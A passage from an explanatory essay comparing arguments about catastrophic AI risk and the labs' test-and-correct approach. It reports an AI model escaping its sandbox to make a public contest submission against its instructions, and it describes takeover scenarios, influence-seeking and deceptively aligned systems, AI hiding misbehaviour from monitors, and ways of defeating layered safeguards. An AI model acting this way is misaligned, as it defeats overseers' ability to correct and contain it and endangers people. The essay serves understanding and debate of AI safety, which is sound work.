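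Christiano's other concern is systems that seek influence. Such a system has good reason to do well in training, because doing well gets it used. He doesn't know how often training will produce one. Influence is useful for many aims, which suggests this could happen often. However, training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right aim before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

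If influence-seeking systems spread, they would mostly make themselves useful while that was the best way to gain influence. A war or serious cyberattack might then cause several automated systems to fail together. Others might stop cooperating once they had more to gain from the breakdown than from cooperating. People might understand this danger in general terms and still do too little about it. Christiano points out that if people deal promptly with every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response.

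In a comment on the post, the researcher Carl Shulman warned that its wording could make the outcome sound too gentle. If the armies that matter are automated by then, losing control of AI means facing a military force that people can't defeat. Christiano's scenario includes something like this, in which commanders give an order and the machines ignore it.

People might not be able to go back to doing things themselves. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines a society that has handed its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then it has no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

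Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, set out a similar worry as a six-part argument. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Carlsmith gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
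|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
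| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers not to rely heavily on these numbers. When he tried low and high values for each claim, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. The last four probabilities multiply to about 10%, so a reader who thinks recent progress has confirmed the first two claims gets roughly twice his original result.

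None of the six claims requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a single project that gets far ahead of the rest. The danger comes largely from how useful the systems are. Carlsmith compares them to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than people, which scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment for solving problems. Then a pandemic breaks out and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine, or a politician learns that they can help win elections. Somebody will give them influence over the outside world, even if people strongly suspect that the chimpanzees would take more when they could.

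He expects people to catch weaker systems misbehaving first, and thinks their response may well prevent a catastrophe. But a developer who penalises lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems will be better at predicting what they can get away with. If visible misbehaviour becomes rarer as AI improves, developers may conclude that they have solved the problem when the systems have only become better at avoiding detection.

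### One chance to get it right

Yudkowsky and Soares expect something much more abrupt. They argue in their book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. According to *The Problem*, the leaders of their institute put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

Like Amodei, they say that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. AI Frontiers' summary of the book compares a model's parameters to DNA. Biologists have linked some genes to particular traits, but they can't predict from a person's genome how that person would behave in a wide range of conditions, and AI developers know even less about their models.

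*The Problem* distinguishes choosing the right goal, which researchers call outer alignment, from getting any particular goal into the system at all, which they call inner alignment. The boat's trainers failed at outer alignment, and the key collector's trainers failed at inner alignment. The institute considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Stories about careless wishes assume that the machine will carry out the wish it is given, and the institute thinks developers are nowhere near being able to ensure that.

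It also argues that a system must be goal-directed to complete long and difficult projects. The chess program Stockfish always plays to win, but it changes its plan whenever its opponent blocks it. An AI that can run a large engineering project would need the same combination of persistence and flexibility. If its goal were wrong, it would treat people who tried to correct it as obstacles.

The institute suggests thinking of a superintelligence as, at the very least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. They would do almost two hundred years of thinking each week. They would still have to wait for experiments, but they could plan each one carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and work with small devices or microorganisms that give quick results. The institute therefore expects a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage soon after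 someone builds it.

Developers would have to get the system's goals right at the "first critical try". Until then, all their evidence would come from systems that had no real chance of taking over. The essay compares this to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. Researchers might develop a theory that predicts how a system will behave once it can take over, but they couldn't fully test the theory without giving a system the chance to do so.

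Useful AI may also change after its developers have tested it. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* argues that an AI that makes scientific discoveries has to learn new facts and skills, which can put it in circumstances that its training didn't cover.

Christiano thinks that if progress were very fast, events would look more like this abrupt picture, and the same basic problems would arise inside one laboratory before AI had spread through the economy. The gradual and abrupt versions therefore share most of their reasoning about aims. They differ mainly in how much warning people would get and how many chances they would have to correct mistakes.

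### The analogy with natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors pass on their genes. It produced people who want sweet food, sex and the respect of their neighbours, which used to help with that. Soares explains on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily until they invented foods like Oreos and Doritos. New technology widened what had been a small gap between what people liked and what was good for them.

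The comparison also suggests that an AI's aims will be hard to predict. Someone who knew only that natural selection favors reproduction would not have predicted that people would enjoy slapstick comedy or prefer their ice cream frozen.

Sperm banks are an especially awkward example for anyone who expects people to want what natural selection rewarded. They let a man have hundreds of children at little cost, but few men queue up to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an online poll offering something even better. For $1, one million children around the world would each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes. Since people have 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having

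1,000,000 ÷ 46 ≈ 21,739 children

Of more than 1,500 respondents, 49% declined the offer. At $10,000, only 30% accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing" and the respondents were not a representative sample.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of the book, Carlsmith points out that natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no idea what genes were. A language model, by contrast, learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before its developers start shaping its behaviour, so training can build on those concepts.

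Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they want and can watch for problems. Other critics question what the ice cream example shows. People who like ice cream have usually eaten and enjoyed it, so experience trained them to want it. On this view, a developer can avoid the equivalent in AI by not rewarding bad behaviour.

In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from people makes human concepts more prominent in an AI, but deny that the AI will therefore pursue kindness or friendship in the sense people intend. They cite chatbots that seem to keep psychotic users psychotic, which the companies presumably did not want. *The Problem* also concedes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that the comparison still holds because both find simple solutions first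 and then build on them.

The analogy with human evolution shows that a process can reward one thing and produce minds that pursue others, and the key collector shows the same on a tiny scale. Neither shows how far an advanced AI's aims would stray. Human evolution is a single case, and it lacked the deliberate selection and ready-made concepts that might keep an AI's aims closer to the target.

### Are trained systems goal-directed enough?

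Both versions assume that advanced AI will pursue its aims persistently. Katja Grace questions this in her 2022 essay for AI Impacts. The arguments for alarm apply to an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences, since almost any extra resource could help it. But an AI might do useful work while pursuing goals much less consistently than that.

Grace imagines a machine that runs on a huge collection of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make houses tidy. A more sophisticated system might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would forecast sales and plan strategy, but it wouldn't invent a technology for controlling customers' brains, because that isn't in the pattern of behaviour it learned.

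One reason to expect AI to become more single-minded is that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, so a capable system might make its preferences consistent. Grace doubts that this would always work. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

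She also doubts that customers will want the most single-minded systems. If relentless pursuit of a goal tends to cause harm, it will cause smaller problems for customers long before it threatens humanity. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to ones who look for unexpected ways to help the company.

Ngo and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't require today's systems to have strong internal goals. They expect planning to become more common because it is an efficient way to handle long tasks. Commercial developments since 2022 partly support them. Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, as a picture generator does, whereas companies now put great effort into agents. But an agent that works on a program until the program runs may still be much closer to Grace's Walmart manager than to a machine whose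 goal is to control everything.

AI would also be safer if its aims were short-term. Grace notes that somebody who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't use that time to get rich and pay for better coaching. Carlsmith agrees, but he expects people to want AI that can run factories and manage long experiments. Training on such tasks could produce long-term aims even if nobody intended them.

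### How wrong would their values have to be?

Even a strongly goal-directed AI might be safe if its values were close enough to human ones. Grace points out that people's values differ from one another's, and that most people don't consider this a catastrophe. Training may leave an AI with values that differ from the intended ones, but nobody has shown that the difference must be zero for the AI to be safe.

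Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one part can ruin the result. For example, a future designed by something with no notion of boredom might repeat one pleasant moment forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators almost never leave out the nose. Omitting a part is a mistake people make when writing a list from memory, whereas systems that learn from many examples tend to make smaller errors.

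Her comparison works best for an AI that imitates typical human choices. It works less well for an AI that searches for the outcome with the highest score, because the search may find cases where its learned values are wrong. Similarly, image classifiers cope well with ordinary photographs, but people who search for misleading pictures can find ones that fool a classifier and wouldn't fool a person. Grace also recognises that d could be very large if training produced a deceptively aligned system, because the aim behind its good behaviour could be almost anything.

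Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could be disastrous if a superintelligence used them to reshape the whole future, but he argues that developers shouldn't build an AI that would do this. He says they need AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, and he thinks this leaves more room for error. An image classifier can be reliable enough for most practical uses without processing images as people do. Similarly, an AI might have quite alien motives and still refuse to go rogue in every situation it actually meets.

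An AI with some other strong aim may look for ways round its own refusals. Ngo and colleagues imagine one that has learned to value both honesty and making money. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from the human one, and it is inventive enough in looking for profit, it will probably find schemes that are honest only by its own definition. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem. He considers it extremely dangerous to depend on alien motives in machines smarter than people, and would want to move quickly to a safer arrangement.

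### Danger without near-certainty

Carlsmith, who wrote his critique shortly before joining Anthropic, complains that people worried about AI often treat an episode of strange behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many ordinary conversations as a sign that it is easier than they feared. Current models often behave well in situations somewhat unlike their training, and he hopes that this will continue long enough for AI to help with safety research.

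*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* goes further and predicts that future advances will resemble past ones and leave existing alignment methods largely intact. The institute replies that a system's behaviour while it is too weak to take over is weak evidence of what it will do later. That may be true, but it makes the institute's confidence hard to test. If good behaviour now is weak evidence of safety later, bad behaviour now should also be fairly weak evidence of disaster, and the case for a probability of disaster above 90% has to rest mainly on the theoretical argument.

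Several reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accept much of its argument but are less confident than its authors. The Argument's reviewer agrees with about half of what the authors say, but thinks they prove much less than they claim and leave two important premises undefended. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the institute offers "moral clarity", while most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. The University of Texas ethics project Ethics Unwrapped finds the authors' parables generally plausible but the argument too speculative for it to judge.

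Another *Book Review* rewrites the title as "If anyone builds it, everyone (probably) dies", but its author still thinks it would be very unwise to build a superintelligence under anything like current conditions. Reviewers can reach that conclusion without sharing the authors' near-certainty, since even Carlsmith's much lower estimate is a roughly one in ten chance that humanity permanently loses control of its future.

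## What changed between the early and later arguments

By the late 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI no longer agreed on why it was dangerous. Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sets out six arguments, three of which concern AI with the wrong aims. The first, which is the early argument, is that a machine may maximise a goal its designers chose badly. The second is that designers may not know how to make a machine pursue whatever goal they choose. The third, a fear of Paul Christiano's, is that competition may push people to hand the economy to systems they no longer understand.

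The remaining arguments would apply even to obedient AI. People may misuse it. Perhaps even the kindest person is unfit to hold the power it would give them, because their values might change beyond recognition over a very long time. And a technology that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did deserves attention even if nobody can say how it will go wrong.

Ngo thought that someone could believe any one of these arguments without believing the others. The main versions differ on nearly every premise.

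| Premise | Early case | Later case, gradual | Later case, abrupt | Misuse, war, competition and raw power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | An ideal planner with a goal | Trained systems spread through the economy | A superintelligence produced by training | Any AI that is very good at science, persuasion or fighting |
| Source of the harmful aim | Designers choose the wrong goal or fail to build in the right one | Training rewards what people can measure, or favours systems that seek influence | Training produces aims nobody chose | People, or pressure to compete |
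| Speed of progress | A sudden jump | Years or decades | Very fast near the end | Any speed, though faster is worse |
| One system or many | One | Many | One is enough | Many, in many hands |
| Can people correct errors? | No, because the system is too far ahead and may have hidden its aims | At first, then less and less | Not after the first critical try | Yes, if institutions keep up |
| Outcome claimed | Extinction or permanent loss of control | Human values lose their influence, perhaps after a violent breakdown | Everyone dies | From war or lasting dictatorship to extinction |

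Some of these differences arose because researchers could now examine capable trained systems. The expected speed of progress changed for other reasons, and more of the argument depends on it.

### Without the sudden jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, finds that three conclusions in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* depend on a discontinuity, or sudden jump, in AI progress: that one AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely. If progress comes in small steps, the best AI at any time is only a little better than its rivals. Weaker systems with bad aims will also have tried and failed to deceive people, so people will know what to look for.

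Christiano and Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still argued that alignment is a problem. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarising Adamczewski's work, points out that an AI has to be far ahead of every other AI to take over alone, but AI systems as a group only have to be far ahead of people for human values to gradually lose their influence.

Anyone who makes the gradual argument has to explain why people wouldn't correct these systems while they were still weak. Shah answers that an obvious fault can still be hard to fix, and that people may keep using a faulty system because it is good enough to be useful. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment. This reader was confident that a 200-year transition would be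 slow enough, but was increasingly unsure about anything faster.

Another reader thought Adamczewski had overlooked a common view. Many people whose concern rested on a sudden jump may have thought the jump less likely than not, but still likely enough to prepare for. That position is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's, which was that catastrophe is likely.

### How much had anyone written down?

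Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones. Ben Garfinkel, later a research fellow at the same institute, wasn't satisfied with the old ones either. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) told an audience of effective altruists that the published case for catastrophic AI accidents consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Most of this writing came before the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Many AI researchers found summaries of the case implausible, but hardly any had answered it point by point.

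Garfinkel also thought the paperclip story had the order wrong. In the story, someone gives a goal to a machine that is already brilliant, whereas in machine learning a system becomes capable by learning from developers' feedback. People's inability to state their preferences precisely also doesn't mean a machine can't learn them. People can't state precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, but they have trained machines to do both.

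In an interview two years later, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel was more sympathetic to the newer arguments but no happier with their documentation. Many of them had been set out only in a couple of blog posts from the previous year, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable advising people to commit millions of dollars or change careers based on those posts alone.

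He also criticised the argument, found in both early and later work, that AI will probably be dangerous because most possible AI designs are. If a plane has ten windows that can each be open or shut, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible arrangements, and at least one window is open in 1,023 of them. Nobody would predict from this that planes will fly with their windows open, because the builders want them shut. The danger from AI likewise depends on whether the process that produces it favours harmless designs.

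This is a good objection to Krakovna and Kramár's assumption of equal likelihood, but it is less reassuring about AI in general. As the key collector showed, developers can't yet check a model's aims as easily as a builder can see whether a window is open.

Garfinkel's complaint about thin support is also less apt now. Carlsmith, Ngo and colleagues, and Yudkowsky and Soares have since set out the later case at length, and Grace and Thorstad have given the kind of detailed criticism he found missing. Even in 2018 he favoured more work on AI safety, estimating that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on its technical or political problems with the very long term in mind.

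### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In one of Yudkowsky's early essays, a person wishes for a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. The wish leaves out most of what the person wants, so the genie may get her out in a way that kills her. Today's language models rarely make that kind of mistake. They usually understand what a person means, and they answer most ethical questions sensibly. Some critics therefore think this refutes the early argument. The institute's members reply that they always expected a superintelligence to understand people, but feared that it wouldn't care.

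In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that this reply misses a problem between getting an AI to understand human values and getting it to care about them. Designers also have to specify those values, which means producing something that rates how good a described outcome is. An AI that merely understands human values might not provide this, since it could lie or stay silent. Barnett thought that OpenAI's GPT-4 came close to providing it, because anyone can describe an outcome to the model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He claims that the institute used to treat specifying human values as a hard problem and that it has turned out to be easier than the institute suggested, though he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about those values.

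Some of the institute's own texts support him. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* likewise warns that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the formal specification might match human intentions poorly.

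Other passages support the institute. Another version of the paper's abstract states that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hibbard about the smiley faces, and Soares and Fallenstein made it with their example of contraception. The early authors evidently expected trouble both in specifying what people want and in getting a machine to care about it. Barnett is right that specifying now looks easier, and Rob Bensinger, a member of the institute, has accepted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language this well so early.

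Whether this makes alignment much easier depends on how the two problems are connected. Yudkowsky says he pointed to the complexity of human values to show how much designers would have to get into an AI's preferences. Getting all of it into the AI's predictions is a different task, and he thinks it is a much easier one.

Bensinger argued that training should correct false beliefs more easily than wrong preferences, because a false belief tends to spoil an AI's performance and a wrong preference may not. An AI that misunderstands chemistry will get experiments wrong, but one that understands it perfectly can use it for any purpose. A critic answered that developers can score conduct as strictly as predictions. If half the training examples reward good behaviour, bad behaviour lowers the score as surely as bad chemistry does. Bensinger replied that a deceptively aligned AI would score as well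 as an aligned one. The argument then shifted from language models' grasp of ethics to how likely training is to produce a deceptively aligned AI.

Soares also objects that judging ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough when a powerful system is searching for whatever the judge rates highest. Suppose a judging model mistakenly gives top marks to one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who tests it on ten harmful plans will probably see no mistakes. An AI that searches a million harmful plans for ones that get top marks should find about 100. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says the early essays didn't demand it. He may be right about the essays, but a human judge with the same error rate would be just as easy to exploit.

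Language models also cast doubt on other parts of the early case. Salib and Goldstein (2025) note in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that early writers often treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would be compatible with human survival. But models that learn by imitating human writing seem to pick up vaguely human goals, and they have become much better at reasoning without obviously turning into maximisers.

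Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last on its own. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, learned in a similar way and came to play moves that experts found alien. The more a system's abilities come from this kind of training, the less reassuring it is that the system began by imitating people.

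### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Even AI with fairly human values might be dangerous, since humans fight wars. Salib and Goldstein expect humans and advanced AI systems to compete for scarce resources, and each side's choice between cooperation and violence will depend partly on what it expects the other to do. They propose giving AI systems that are capable enough basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from peace.

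Other arguments concern what people do to one another. Ngo says leaders could use automated surveillance and enforcement to make a dictatorship almost impossible to overthrow. Garfinkel says AI could shift the balance of power between countries, or change weapons in ways that make it easier to start a war by mistake. He considers these dangers plausible and badly under-researched, but doubts that a medium-sized war would permanently change humanity's prospects. Adamczewski notes that misuse, war and the erosion of values through competition would rarely threaten humanity's existence. Shah adds that it isn't clear why these dangers are special to AI, since any important technology can be misused or fought over.

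The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or machines used that power. There may be some cheap technology that could destroy civilisation, a possibility Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of one, but if one exists, superintelligence might find it in years rather than centuries and put it within reach of people who could never have developed it themselves.

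One of Nielsen's examples is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI will give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked. Developers can train models to refuse to help, but other people can retrain any model that is released openly. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing such safeguards cost only a few hundred dollars.

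In Nielsen's view, then, solving the design problems would not make it safe to build superintelligence. He even thinks that much alignment research has made things worse, because making AI obedient also makes it easier to sell. Training on human ratings made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, and its success brought money and talent into the race to build more powerful systems.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies usually let people innovate and then deal with the problems, and that they will have AI to help. He replies that this works only if institutions can keep up. Sudden advances can surprise even well-informed people. Admiral William Leahy, an expert on explosives, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen may be right, but his argument brings back a premise about speed and also relies on attack being easier than defence. He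 is right that nothing guarantees a defence against every cheap weapon, but that doesn't show how often defence will fail.

### Which premise carries each argument

A made-up calculation gives a sense of how much depends on each premise. For the arguments about misaligned AI, the chance of catastrophe is roughly

P(capability comes first) × P(the system is harmful) × P(nobody corrects the harm in time)

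Each chance assumes that the earlier parts have already happened. The inputs below are illustrations, not anybody's estimates.

| Illustrative view | Capability first | Harmful | Not corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |
| Relaxed | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Alarmed, but trusts correction | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Relaxed, but distrusts correction | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 19% |

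The alarmed result is about 17 times the relaxed one. Disagreement about correction contributes a factor of 4.5, disagreement about whether the system is harmful a factor of 3, and disagreement about whether capability arrives before safety only 1.3. These proportions would change with other inputs, but many people who disagree about the danger already accept that capability is ahead, so their estimates can differ mainly on the other two premises.

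In the early argument, a sudden jump in capability and a treacherous turn make it almost certain that correction will fail. Someone who rejects both can accept the rest of the argument and still put the probability of catastrophe fairly low. Christiano and Carlsmith don't rely on the jump, so they need another reason for correction to fail. They say that people will depend on the systems too much, or compete too hard, to act on the warnings they get. Failure for these reasons seems less certain than failure because a system outwits people overnight, which fits Carlsmith's fairly modest estimates.

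Yudkowsky and Soares need all three premises to be nearly certain. For the product of the three probabilities to exceed 90%, each must exceed 90%, and if they are equal, each must be about 97%. Their book therefore has to show that training will almost certainly give a superintelligence harmful aims and that people won't get a second chance. The evolutionary analogy supports the claim about training, but hardly enough to make it almost certain.

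The premises are also connected in a way the formula doesn't show. A system that conceals its aims is more likely to be released in a harmful state and harder to correct afterwards, so anyone who becomes more worried about deception should raise two of the numbers together.

Nielsen's argument doesn't fit the formula that powerful AI is dangerous if it is built before its design problems are solved. If superintelligence is dangerous because of what people can do with it, the danger remains even when safety research finishes first. His argument depends on the existence of a cheap and devastating technology that institutions can't contain.

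### Should changing reasons make people suspicious?

Garfinkel called it "justification drift" when a community keeps the same conclusion while its reasons for it change. He compared it to a dashboard warning light. It doesn't prove that anything is wrong, but people who see it should check whether they are looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo agrees that the growing number of arguments is weak evidence against their quality, especially when it's unclear which assumptions they share.

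One reply is that the people in the field changed. Some researchers joined because of the early arguments, disagreed with parts of them and developed their own. A reader of Adamczewski's work thought the field's boundaries had moved too, since some people in 2010 surely feared mainly AI in the hands of bad people, but nobody counted them as part of the AI safety community. Wei Dai, who took part in the early discussions, recalls that several supposedly new concerns were present from the start, including the dangers of competition between many AI systems.

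The best-known figures don't seem to have swapped one excuse for another. Christiano was already sceptical of treating AI as exceptional in 2014, when people were discussing Bostrom's book, so he didn't invent the gradual version of the argument to rescue a belief in sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky still expects something abrupt. The field as a whole may still have been too slow to ask what else its argument lost when it dropped the assumption of a sudden jump.

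Another reply to Garfinkel is that the early arguments were right in the abstract, but people applied them too literally. It may be true that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, that most goals make power useful, and that AI will eventually improve very fast. None of this implies that one particular machine will take over within days. On this view, later authors supplied the premises the abstract arguments had always needed, much as scientists fill in a rough early theory.

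Garfinkel largely accepts this about values and power, where he thinks people drew too strong a conclusion from true claims, but he doesn't accept it about speed. Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected growth to become much faster, but they disagreed about whether the change would be sudden and confined to one place. If it won't be, the early case contained a false premise, and calling it an abstraction doesn't correct that.

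How much confidence people should lose after abandoning an argument depends on how much they relied on it. Someone who thought catastrophe likely only because of a sudden jump should become much less worried once they stop expecting one, and should then judge the gradual argument as if hearing it for the first time. People who never relied on the jump have no reason to become less worried. A change in recommendations along with reasons is also a good sign, since people merely protecting a conclusion have little cause to revise what follows from it. The institute went from developing theory to asking governments to stop AI development, while Christiano worked on training methods.

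Several reasons can add up to more than one, but only if they can fail separately. Suppose there are three ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If all three routes depend on one assumption that has a 12% chance of being true, their combined probability can't be more than 12%, even if people think of more routes that depend on it.

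The gradual and abrupt versions of the later case are closer to this second situation. Both assume that training can give capable systems persistent aims that nobody intended, so evidence against that would weaken both. Ngo came to think that his arguments overlapped more than he had supposed, and he now treats the ones about maximisers, unintended goals and gradual loss of control as parts of a single argument that people would be creating a second species more intelligent than their own. The argument about misuse is more independent, because people could misuse even a perfectly obedient AI, though it too requires AI to become very powerful.

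Ngo also offers a comparison he credits to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before nuclear weapons existed, people might have feared deliberate use, accidental detonation, a much larger chain reaction than expected or political instability. A movement against the weapons in the 1930s might have been as divided about its reasons as AI safety researchers are now, but its members would still have been right to worry.

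## The case for testing and correcting AI as it is built

Much of the disagreement about AI's dangers is about whether people can correct its faults in time. Many people at the leading laboratories think they can, as long as developers find and fix each system's faults before building a more powerful one. People who hold this view reject step 5 of the argument because they expect the first serious failures to be small enough to survive and learn from. They also partly reject step 2, because they think developers must know how to make each system safe enough for its abilities but don't need a finished theory before they start.

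OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* explains how the company came to this view. It once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people, to arrive in a single leap. Developers could then use earlier systems only as practice, which is how OpenAI treated GPT-2, a language model that was weak by later standards, when it at first withheld it. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching what happens when people use the current one, so releasing a system can help with safety.

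### The working cycle

Developers train a model, then test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users. If the model is too weak to do great harm, they can argue that it is safe for that reason alone. Otherwise they add safeguards and ask a "red team" to try to defeat them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving the red team advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might try much harder. The developers then give a few users access, watch what the model does and widen access if all goes well. They use whatever goes wrong to improve the tests, training and safeguards.

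Shah and colleagues plan two defences against a misaligned model. The first is to train it well. The second is to assume that the training has failed and treat the model like an employee who may be a spy, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. They warn that developers may not want to correct bad behaviour by training the model on the monitor's output, since it might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

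OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one full turn of the cycle. The company had a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When employees began using it, they saw misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed. In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for a public submission, and the model got out of its sandbox to make one. Earlier models had given up at such barriers.

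OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines a whole series of actions, because each action can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI re-ran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught much more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

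This is fairly good evidence that the cycle can deal with a fault that testing misses, though it is a company's account of its own success over a short period. The correction was also incomplete. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it. That did no harm because the method was only a better way to train a small model, but closing the submission would have been little use if it had contained something dangerous.

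### Why not work everything out first?

One reason to test and correct AI as it is built is that researchers are bad at guessing which problems will matter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives two examples from the history of neural networks. Researchers long worried, on theoretical grounds, that training might get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed elsewhere. This turned out to be less of an obstacle than they feared. But they were surprised by how easily a slightly altered input could fool a network.

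Anthropic also thinks that researchers need to study the most capable models. Some safety methods, such as having an AI criticise answers against written principles, don't work on small models. Some faults, such as skilful deception, may not exist in less capable models. And if large models are very dangerous, convincing people of this will probably require a large model.

These are good reasons for a safety-minded company to build the technology it worries about, but that should make everyone a little uncomfortable. Anthropic recognises the trade-off. It trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022, but used it only for safety research until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. It also proposed training deceptive tendencies into models too weak to do damage, so that researchers could study some dangers before they appeared in a powerful system.

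Weak systems also do less harm when they fail. The AI that drove its boat in circles wasted some computing time, and researchers learned a lasting lesson about rewards from it. If a training method tends to produce bad aims, developers would much rather find out from a system that plays games than from one that runs factories. Gradual release also gives everyone else time to adjust.

Finally, several imperfect safeguards can add up to a good one. OpenAI compares its layers of protection to those in aviation and nuclear power. Suppose an AI attempts something harmful, and each of three safeguards has a one in ten chance of missing it. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that the attempt gets through is

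0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But suppose that in 2% of cases the AI knows a trick that defeats all three. The chance is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%

That is about 21 times as high, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly change it. Layers work well against accidents but less well against a system that understands them and can look for a way through, unless developers make the layers very different from one another.

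### Gradual progress, but not necessarily slow

This approach depends on AI improving in steps small enough to learn from. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption "approximate continuity". They expect general abilities to rise fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort. They say that if AI jumped in one step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human work obsolete, there would very likely be a major problem that nobody had foreseen.

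They don't assume that progress will be slow. If AI does more and more of the research, the effort going into AI could itself grow extremely fast. They illustrate this with an economic growth model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and k is a constant that depends partly on the available computing power:
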